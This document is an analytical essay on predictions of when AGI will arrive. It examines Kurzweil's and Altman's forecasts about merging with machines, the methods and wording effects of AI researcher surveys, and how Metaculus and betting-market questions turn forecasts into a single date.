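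Musk said in August 2024 that about 400 electrodes were providing signals in Neuralink's second patient. The brain has about 80 billion neurons, so that is one working electrode for every 200 million neurons. In the same interview, he said the link might carry a megabit per second in five years. To reach that from about 10 bits per second today, the rate would have to double roughly every two months until August 2029.

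Even a faster connection between brain and machine might not produce joint thinking. *We Are the Borg*, The American Scholar's review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, cites the book's example of IBM's Watson, the computer that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Asked which body has 736 members elected every five years, Watson correctly answered the European Parliament, but its third guess was "universal suffrage". Kurzweil concedes that Watson's processing was quite alien to human thought. Current models make far fewer blunders of this kind, but a machine can give excellent answers without representing anything in a form that a brain could use directly, and someone would have to build the translation between them.

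### Altman's wider definition

Altman wrote in *The Merge* that "most guesses seem to be between 2025 and 2075". He was describing talk in Silicon Valley, though people often attribute the range to him. The guesses were for the year when people and machines would merge or, failing that, when AI or a genetically enhanced species would surpass people. Someone who expected AI to defeat humanity in 2040 would therefore have given the same guess as someone who expected a happy union that year.

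Altman thought the merge had "already started" and was a few years in. As evidence, he said that phones tell people what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. He thought the merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". The blogger Alex Hudson (2017) replied in *We're not in the merge* that he was fairly sure it had not begun. He also objected that Altman's merge was not the singularity in the traditional sense, because it assumes that the machines will want to take people along.

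Whether a 2017 prediction that people would merge with machines by 2030 comes true depends on what counts as merging. If dependence on phones and chatbots counts, the prediction was already true in 2017. If merger means a brain and a computer thinking as one system, nobody has come close, and the prediction will probably fail. Altman's definition is also looser than Licklider's, which requires the person to set the goals. Someone whose phone determines what she thinks would have merged by Altman's definition but not by Licklider's. A scientist who uses a chatbot to test her own hypotheses would meet both definitions.

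Altman has continued to describe the merger as gradual. In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", in a post quoted by TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. In May 2026 he said OpenAI wanted to build tools "to augment and elevate people", not to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasts this with his earlier argument that merging offered people their best chance. The two positions are consistent under his loose definition of merging, which includes using any tool that augments its user enough.

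Merge Labs is working on the strict kind of merger. MPost's *OpenAI Leads Seed Investment In Merge Labs To Advance AI-Powered Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that the company came out of secrecy in January 2026 with $252 million, and that OpenAI was the largest investor. The company wants much higher bandwidth than existing interfaces provide, without putting anything into brain tissue. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* reports that Merge Labs hopes to connect to neurons through molecules and send information by ultrasound, and that a commercial product may take years or decades. UNIAN adds that Altman has said he would not have anything implanted in his own head.

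Reporters have also applied the word "merge" to today's implants. In *The Merge*, *LIFE* magazine's cover story on Arbaugh, Ashlee Vance writes that while other people reach AI through chat windows, Arbaugh would have it "fused right into his brain". The implant Vance describes lets Arbaugh move a cursor, so he also uses a chat window to ask an AI something.

### Nineteen years to the singularity

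Kurzweil's 2045 date does not change, so the number of years left drops by one every January and a magazine can run the story again. Darren Orf covered the prediction for *Popular Mechanics* in July 2025, in *A Scientist Says Humans Will Reach the Singularity Within 20 Years* (Orf, 2025). By January 2026 the figure was 19. The Croatian newspaper *Glas Slavonije* reprinted the new version in full that November as *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026).

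Orf writes that in 1999 Kurzweil expected AGI once technology could do a trillion calculations a second, which he predicted for 2029. Kurzweil gave the same number in a 2024 TED talk, transcribed by The Singju Post, when he recalled having thought that AGI would need "about a trillion calculations per second". But he was talking about a chart of computing speed per dollar. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he puts recent computers at half a trillion calculations per second for each inflation-adjusted dollar. Without "per dollar", a trillion calculations per second is a very low threshold, since Kurzweil's published estimates for a single brain are at least ten thousand times higher. A supercomputer had already passed that speed before he made the 1999 prediction.

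On the radio program Science Friday, Kurzweil defined AGI as the point where "a computer can do anything a human can do", not by any speed. The hardware figure was his estimate of what would make this possible. The Hungarian site Origo correctly writes the number as a thousand billion but mistakenly adds the word *trillió* in brackets, which in Hungarian means a million times as much.

Orf's first version defines the singularity as the merging of human and machine intelligence and traces the term to quantum physics. Sputnik Türkiye's *Fütürist Kurzweil’den ‘insanlık tekilliğe 19 yıl içinde ulaşacak’ iddiası* (2026) and Origo repeat both points. The definition matches Kurzweil's 2024 book, but Vinge and others use the term without requiring a merger. The quantum physics origin is wrong, because the metaphor comes from black holes, as the Russian agency RIA Novosti explained in March 2026.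 RIA Novosti also credits Kurzweil with another definition, the moment when people can no longer control AI, which is hard to reconcile with his picture of people and AI becoming a single hybrid species.

The date for AGI became unclear in a different way. At TED in 2024, Kurzweil said he was sticking with five years, meaning 2029. The 2026 version of Orf's article still includes the remark, though five years from then would be 2031. Origo leaves out the talk and reports that Kurzweil expects AGI within five years, a few lines after giving the date as 2029. A reader could easily conclude that he had postponed his forecast.

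Life extension is a third prediction, about medicine. Orf quotes Kurzweil as expecting that from the early 2030s scientific progress will give people back each year they lose to aging. Kurzweil adds that this doesn't guarantee living forever, since accidents would still happen. Origo omits the qualification and says that aging will become practically stoppable. RIA Novosti reports him as predicting that aging will be solved within five to ten years and that, after the singularity, copying minds will make death optional. Medicine could extend life without any implant, and an AGI could exist without extending anyone's life, but in RIA Novosti's account AGI, merger and immortality read like stages of one event.

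Other writers have swapped the dates. *The Singularity Is Coming Soon*, on Braden Kelley's blog, moves the singularity to 2029, while HowStuffWorks' *The Singularity by 2045, Plus 6 Other Ray Kurzweil Predictions* has machines overtaking human intelligence only in 2045. Ra2ej's *A Scientist Says Humans Will Reach The Singularity Within 19 Years* also describes the merger as computers surpassing people. Someone who read only the last two would think Kurzweil expects AI to reach that level in the 2040s, although he expects it by 2029.

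Progress in AI is not necessarily progress toward merger. Orf ends by noting that Kurzweil foresaw an important technological moment at the end of this decade and that no evidence currently points the other way. That is reasonable for 2029, but the article's headline is about 2045. Better chatbots make the 2029 date more credible, but they provide little evidence about whether nanobots can cross from a capillary to a neuron. Kurzweil also once expected merger much sooner. The Week's *Get ready for Singularity* quotes him predicting in 2003 that machine intelligence would "merge with our biological brains" by 2030.

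In a short article in October 2026, the Romanian agency Mediafax gave separate dates for human-level AI (2029), brain interfaces (the 2030s) and the millionfold increase in intelligence (2045). It said these were predictions, not capabilities anyone had demonstrated.

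## Surveys of AI researchers

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, company leaders and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. The median expert thought AGI 80 percent likely before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

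AGI here means a commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

The experts' even-odds date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and they give a 20 percent chance that it does not. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so even odds fall in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

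Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the main series of surveys that poll only AI researchers. The 2023 round, the latest with published results, drew answers from 2,778 researchers and gave the dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor. Grace ran another round in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025 still described its results as "coming soon".

### From thousands of answers to one year

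The dates in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* come from a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). They tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found 18,459 working email addresses. They offered $50 for taking part, and 15 percent responded. To keep the survey short, they gave each person a random selection of the questions, so 1,714 people dated HLMI and 774 dated full automation.

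Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10 percent chance within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 50. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to estimate that respondent's probability for every other year. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows a respondent who gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gives 99.98 percent. Using curves that match every answer exactly produced almost the same overall result.

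Finally, the researchers averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. If three experts put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 10, 45 and 95 percent, the average would be 50 percent and the group's date would be 2047, even though none of them had put the chance at 50 percent.

The 2047 date is based on averages, although people often call it the median answer. The median of those three chances is 45 percent, so a date based on medians would be a little later. The choice between average and median matters more for full automation. Adamczewski found that a large majority of respondents gave it a very low chance of arriving by 2040 or 2060, while a few gave it a high chance and raised the average.

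### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how many years it would be until a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of having arrived. They asked the other half how likely the milestone was to arrive within a given number of years. Adamczewski lists the median answers for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) before any curve fitting.

| Question about HLMI | Median answer |
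|---|---|
| How many years until a 10% chance? | 5 years |
| How many years until a 50% chance? | 20 years |
| How many years until a 90% chance? | 50 years |
| How likely within 10 years? | 10% |
| How likely within 20 years? | 30% |
| How likely within 40 years? | 50% |

Respondents asked to name a year put a 50 percent chance 20 years away. Those asked to name a probability gave 30 percent at 20 years and did not reach 50 percent until 40 years. The surveyors assigned the questions at random, so the difference must come from the questions rather than the respondents.

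After curve fitting and averaging, the date with a 50 percent chance was 2040 (17 years away) for people asked for a year and 2057 (34 years away) for people asked for a probability. Grace and colleagues gave the two groups equal weight to get 2047. They found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022, and they do not know which form of the question is more accurate. Perhaps asking for the year when the chance reaches 90 percent leads people to assume the event will happen, while people asked for a probability can easily give a low one.

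### The dates from 2012 to 2023

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked respondents for the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing.

| Group | Responses | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
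| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

The overall date matches the AGI group's because that group was the largest and the other three gave later dates. Its members were also committed to building general AI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts. Müller and Bostrom's summary gives a range of 2040 to 2050, which represents the four groups better than 2040 alone.

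The average date, 2081, was much later than the median. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and one person who chose 5000 instead of 2040 would raise the average of 170 answers by about 17 years while barely affecting the median. Seven people answered "never" to the 50 percent question, and Müller and Bostrom left them out of both figures.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI in the 1960s, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To find out whether other skeptics had stayed away, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to answer, and three did. Two expected HLMI earlier than their group's median and one expected it much later, but three answers are too few to show whether skeptics were underrepresented. Müller and Bostrom stressed that they wanted to "gauge the perception" among experts, not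 to produce well-founded predictions.

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI more loosely than Grace and her colleagues did later. Their definition required a machine to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", while Grace's required it to do every task. The later date of 2061 from Grace's 2016 survey therefore does not show that experts had become more pessimistic since 2013. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 authors she and her colleagues contacted for that survey responded, or 21 percent.

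| Grace's survey | Responses | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 10% chance | Full automation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Another team surveyed researchers in 2019 but, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), reworded many of the questions, so its results are hard to compare with those of the other surveys in the series.

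The date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues also invited authors from more venues in 2023, but those from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. Respondents asked for the probability of HLMI by a given year tend to give later dates than those asked for the year it reaches a given probability, but even they expected a shorter wait in 2023 than the combined forecast of 2022.

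Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks moved earlier by only one year on average. Most of these tasks were already less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. Still, researchers seem to have changed their general outlook more than their opinion of any particular skill. The 2047 forecast is also three years old and predates most of the progress that a forecaster in late 2026 would want to consider.

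### Sixty-nine years between tasks and occupations

Since an occupation is presumably made up of tasks, full automation should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. But in 2023, respondents gave full automation a median chance of 2 percent within 20 years, compared with 30 percent for HLMI. In all three of Grace's surveys, the dates by which respondents gave each a 50 percent chance were more than sixty years apart.

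Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they offer several possible explanations. They told respondents to assume no major disruption to science only when asking about HLMI. That difference in wording could explain the gap only if many respondents expected a disaster that would set research back by decades.

They also asked about full automation last, after respondents had dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job likely to be among the last automated. This order seems a more likely cause, because someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate has a concrete reason to choose a late date, while "every task" brings no particular obstacle to mind.

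Respondents may also have considered physical work only when they read about occupations, or assumed that employers had to adopt the machines for a milestone to count as reached. The definitions of both milestones included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but some respondents may have overlooked it.

Small differences in how respondents read "every" might also change their forecasts. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do most of the tasks people are paid for. The median answers were 25 years for an even chance of automating 90 percent of tasks and 50 years for 99 percent. A respondent who ignored a few awkward tasks could therefore name a date decades earlier than one who took "every" literally.

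Skilled forecasters show a similar gap. In a 2022 tournament described in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. They gave only a 13 percent chance that AGI would exist by 2070 if it was defined as cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labor or transforms the world to a comparable degree.

Another result supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area had come toward human-level performance since they began working in it. At that pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. But reaching human level in one research area is easier than in all of them, and most researchers do not work on problems such as robotic surgery.

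Respondents' answers about which jobs would last longest also cast some doubt on the later date. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, where AI had advanced especially fast by late 2026, followed by jobs in science and then health care.

Quoting either 2047 or 2116 alone as the year when researchers expect machines to be able to do everything people do is misleading, because both dates come from the same survey. They are 69 years apart, nearly three times the 24-year wait researchers forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

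### Coding, mathematics and other milestones

The researchers also forecast when AI would manage narrower tasks. Levermore (2023) checked the tasks from the 2016 survey and judged that the experts had expected AI to manage nine of them by 2023 and that it had managed ten.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. The experts got 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50 percent. They would have scored 0.26 if they had made every predicted wait one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had shortened every wait by the same factor. Since both changes worsen the score, the forecasts were not consistently early or late. He had first calculated 0.19, then changed his mind about two tasks,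 playing StarCraft and explaining a computer's moves in games.

AI has advanced faster in coding and mathematics than researchers expected in the 2023 survey. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could, without human help, build a website that takes payments and download and improve an open language model. AI agents could do both by 2026. Respondents also expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three, according to the Patel quotation in Noahpinion's essay on the intelligence explosion.

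Researchers also expected AI to need 22 years before it could routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals. AI now proves such theorems, but the survey also required it to come up with them, and whether it can do that is harder to judge. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before either mathematical feat, but a gap that long is no longer possible.

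Three tasks were clearly achieved earlier than forecast, one arguably was, and none was late. But no task could have counted as late yet, because none of the forecast dates has passed. For example, respondents expected it to be 17 years before robots could install the wiring in a new house. Robots still cannot do this, but the task will not count as late until 2040.

Earlier forecasts for physical jobs look less cautious. *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn't a great guide* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) lists the dates forecast in 2016 for AI to be better than people at driving trucks (2027), retail work (2031) and surgery (2053). Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for all three, but earlier dates for AI research, the only desk job of the four. HLMI requires AI to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest one, and a proof that arrives 24 years early does not bring HLMI forward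 by 24 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was also too cautious about software. The institute asked what time horizon AI would reach by the end of 2026. A time horizon is the length of task that AI completes with 80 percent success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

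Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on questions about 2025. This is a reason not to trust forecasters' long-range dates just because they did best on short-range questions.

### Who answers and how much they know

The survey's response rate was 15 percent, so its results could be skewed if the people who didn't respond hold different views. Grace and colleagues reply that surveys with more than 20,000 invitations typically get a response rate of about 10 percent. They described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to respond. Few people who started the survey dropped out, and on average 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it.

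They also looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry responded at 61 percent of the overall rate, and people with at least 1,000 citations at 69 percent. Among respondents, citation counts made no significant difference to HLMI forecasts, which is reassuring. But a comparison of jobs and citations can't show whether the industry researchers who didn't respond, some of whom would have known about unreleased models, agreed with those who did.

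Only 7.6 percent of respondents had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive. Grace and colleagues cite this as evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. It also means that most people whose answers produced the 2047 date had not studied the question closely.

Grace accepts that AI researchers are not skilled forecasters, and Wiblin and Harris report that she considers the researchers' guesses weak evidence. She argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that governments have to act on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than a decision-maker's unstated ones. Grace and colleagues add that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate.

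Averaging forecasts works when people err in different directions, because their errors cancel out. It does not help when a question's wording pushes everyone the same way, and inviting another 20,000 researchers would not fix that. Grace and colleagues rightly ask each question in more than one form and report the differences. But averaging 17 years with 34 does not show which is closer to the truth, or whether either is close.

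Wording can matter far more than this. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5 percent. When they saw examples of rare events, such as a death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen an effect of this size only once. The effect also concerned very small risks, so it is weak evidence of the size of the error in a date for HLMI.

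### Choosing which date to report

A writer can take any of at least five even-odds dates from the 2023 survey.

| Date | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 2040 | HLMI, from people asked for a year |
| 2047 | HLMI, from both forms of the question |
| 2057 | HLMI, from people asked for a probability |
| 2073 | HLMI and full automation combined, using medians |
| 2116 | Full automation of labor, from both forms |

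Adamczewski found that people report the HLMI date far more widely than the full automation date, although Grace and colleagues give the two equal prominence. He calculated the 2073 date to give the survey one headline result that did not depend on the choice between them. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his analysis at length, and its author offers to bet against people with much shorter timelines.

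Adamczewski himself was more cautious, with only moderate confidence that combining the two milestones was an improvement and very low confidence that medians were better than averages. He advised against reporting any single year and suggested giving a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Those dates show how uncertain the experts are, but not the disagreement between the answers about tasks and the answers about occupations.

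Writers also give reasons to discount the date they don't put first. Sarma and colleagues open their summary with 2047, then say that full automation, which has a later date, "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". That explanation conflicts with the survey's instructions, which were to ignore adoption.

The Forecasting Research Institute made a different mistake with its own panel. It reported that experts gave a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a rapid scenario matched events best. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25 percent. The institute restored the original wording after critics pointed this out, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. For the 2026 question about AGI, respondents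 also had to predict the panel's opinion. They had to say when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, which could be some years after it does.

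## Crowd forecasts and the wording of the question

Grace's respondents answered once and had to guess how literally to take "every task". On a forecasting platform, anyone can answer a question, change their answer at any time, and read several paragraphs about what would count. Metaculus, which runs the best-known questions of this kind, has asked since 2020 when the first "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI will appear. In mid-2026, Metaculus listed a median forecast of September 2027 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and November 2030 for general AI, from about 1,900. Either date can appear in a headline as the date of AGI, but an AI could meet both sets of conditions and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

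### From 1,900 curves to one date

A Metaculus forecaster draws a curve that spreads her probability over every year to 2199 and leaves a little for later or never. Metaculus averages each person's latest curve, much as Grace and colleagues averaged their respondents' probabilities. The community date is the median of the averaged curve.

Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight. It numbers them from oldest to newest and weights the nth in proportion to e^√n. With 1,800 forecasts, the newest 200 carry about 90% of the weight. The date can therefore jump when news attracts a different group of people, even if nobody has changed their mind.

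Forecasters earn points for putting high probability on what happens, and the scoring rule rewards them for stating their honest beliefs. They rarely earn much money. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the human entrants in a seasonal Metaculus contest shared $5,000. However, one developer of forecasting software turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet real money.

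Betting money gives traders a reason to be careful, but this incentive works badly for distant or unlikely events. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that Polymarket traders put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 9 percent early in the year. If a trader thinks the right figure is 3 percent and the bet pays out in a year, she can buy the other side for 91 cents and expect 97 cents back, a gain of less than 7 percent. That return is hardly worth the trouble, so the price may stay too high. A Metaculus forecaster ties up no money, but if she carelessly gives a date of 2045, she may not lose any points until then.

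### The Atari game and the model Ferrari

To count as weakly general, a single AI system must meet four conditions and be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress in a game.

| Condition for weakly general AI | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Arguably met |
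| Score 90% on a hardened version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to | Very probably met |
| Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Ability met; training limit doubtful |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen and normal controls | Not shown when last counted, in February |

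Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) attributes that count to Ethan Mollick. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the game. But those are three different systems, and GPT-3 scored only about 78 percent on Winogrande, the harder test that the question gives as an example. Current models are much stronger overall, so one of them could probably pass all three tests. However, a company that trains a model on much of the internet has almost certainly included more than ten SAT exams, which breaks the question's limit.

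In 2023 *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* called the Turing test the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the machine fail. If Mollick is right, machines passed it before they passed the test based on an old video game. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* considers the question settled in spirit since 2020, when GPT-3 and the game-playing program Agent57 appeared. That is too generous, because Agent57 could not hold a conversation and needed far more than 100 hours of practice.

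Including a game makes sense because, as Epoch AI argues, an AI that can learn an unfamiliar game could probably also learn a job while doing it. But Epoch AI recommends obscure games, and *Montezuma's Revenge* is famous. A language model's training data probably includes walkthroughs of it, so the model might succeed by recalling them.

Newer models do learn unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels when it used the adapter that preserved its reasoning. Astra also finished the puzzle game *Portal*, although according to Notebookcheck the game was paused whenever the model needed to think. *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps, so a slow model would need the same pauses. The Metaculus wording limits the amount of play but does not obviously forbid pauses. The question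 is probably still open more because nobody has run this test on a current model and published the result than because models lack the ability.

General AI has harder conditions.

| Condition for general AI | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to unmask the machine | No known test of this length |
| Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware | Not met |
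| Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and 90% on average | Average met; one subject has a faulty answer key |
| Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt | Very probably met |

Researchers who rechecked MMLU in 2024 found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they examined. An AI that knew virology perfectly could therefore score below 75 percent and fail to meet the condition.

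The Ferrari kit tests a real ability. In early 2025 Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI, judged that the leading models lagged furthest in robotics and coding. They have since caught up in coding. In robotics, *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can control an entire humanoid robot and has much better finger control. Assembling a kit with hundreds of small parts is still a long job, and one bad joint can spoil the rest. But an AI could match people at all cognitive work without being able to assemble the kit, so this condition may delay the date for reasons unrelated to AGI as most people define it.

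The question may be settled without any system building the car. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money market, lists three ways to settle it. A system can demonstrate all the required abilities, its developers can credibly state that it could, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. The official date is when the system's abilities first became public, which may be well before the question is settled.

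Some forecasters think even these conditions are too easy to meet. Traders in a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76 percent chance that the system that settles the Metaculus question would not be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI.

### Dates that moved both ways

Sarma and colleagues note that in 2020 the Metaculus community expected general AI in roughly fifty years, and by early 2025 in about five. Saved copies of the Metaculus questions *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), including some kept by Longterm Wiki, show how the forecasts changed afterward, though the dates of some copies are approximate.

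| When | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Around the start of 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| Mid-2025 | May 2027 | August 2033 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The forecast date for weakly general AI had already fallen sharply in the spring of 2022. Google had just introduced PaLM, a language model that could explain jokes, and DeepMind had introduced Gato, a single network that could chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. ChatGPT followed in November and GPT-4 in March 2023. At one point the community expected weakly general AI by October 18, 2025, the date quoted in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. One trader there bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025, correctly on the Metaculus criteria, citing *Montezuma's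 Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system.

During 2025 the forecast date for general AI moved more than three years later. Some delay is natural as time passes without AGI. The invented forecaster's median date for AGI was the end of 2029. If 2026 ends without AGI, her chance of arrival by the end of 2029 falls from 50 to about 47 percent. Each year after 2029 adds only about 2 points, so her median moves to the spring of 2031. But a few months of waiting can't explain a delay of three years, and no single event obviously does. The move back toward earlier dates in 2026 is easier to understand, because it came as AI passed the level on METR's time-horizon test that experts had expected only at the end of the year.

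Critics sometimes treat a long run of revisions in one direction as proof of bad forecasting. They have a point, because a forecaster who expects to give AGI by 2035 a higher probability next year should raise it now. Good revisions should therefore be hard to predict, and if someone could have made money by betting on the next one, the forecasts were flawed.

Forecasters can be surprised repeatedly and still revise their dates sensibly each time. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Daniel Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 percent chance to the speedup in AI progress that occurred in 2026, so he was right to revise a lot when it happened. In November, after METR's report on progress inside Anthropic, many people moved their dates earlier. But Mowshowitz argues that they should have done so months before, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast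 they were progressing.

The fall from fifty years to five seems to reflect both real surprise and slow reaction. The Metaculus dates have since moved both ways, and a bet made in early 2025 that they would keep getting earlier would have been losing for about a year.

### Questions that all sound like AGI

Metaculus and the betting markets have many other questions that a newspaper could reasonably describe as forecasts of AGI. In 2025 the page for Barnett's question about the Kurzweil–Kapor bet listed a related question, with a forecast of a 96 percent chance of human–machine parity before 2040. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median forecast of May 2029.

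| Question | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Human–machine parity before 2040 | A machine outscores two of three graduate students on a two-hour exam | 96% (2025) |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | A machine passes the bet's Turing test by the end of 2029 | 85% (2025) |
| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test | A machine fools judges who know how AI systems fail | Median May 2029 (2025) |
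| A million dollars before 2030 | An AI turns $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within months | 13% (2025) |
| OpenAI achieves AGI by 2030 | One named company gets there | 40% (Kalshi, January 2026) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | An AI beats top professionals at nearly all desk work, at a limited cost | Median 2050, if AGI arrives this century (2026) |

The parity question is probably the easiest for a machine to satisfy, although it sounds the most ambitious. The machine does not have to pass for a person or move anything, the deadline is 2040, and forecasters are told to assume that someone sets the exam. Machines may well be good enough to pass already.

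The two Turing tests are closer. Both take at least two hours, but forecasters gave the Kapor bet an 85 percent chance of being passed before 2030, while the other test's median of May 2029 implies a little more than 50 percent. Expert judges make the other test harder. It also has no organizer, so a machine could be capable of passing for years before anyone tested it, whereas the bet has a foundation that is supposed to hold a final session in 2029. The two questions also had different forecasters, 525 for the bet and 175 for the other test, which may account for some of the gap.

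The million-dollar question got a much lower probability because the AI needs more than knowledge to succeed. It has to find real customers, and someone has to risk $100,000 on it and make the result public. Kalshi's figure is lower than a forecast for AGI in general would be, because another company could achieve AGI first.

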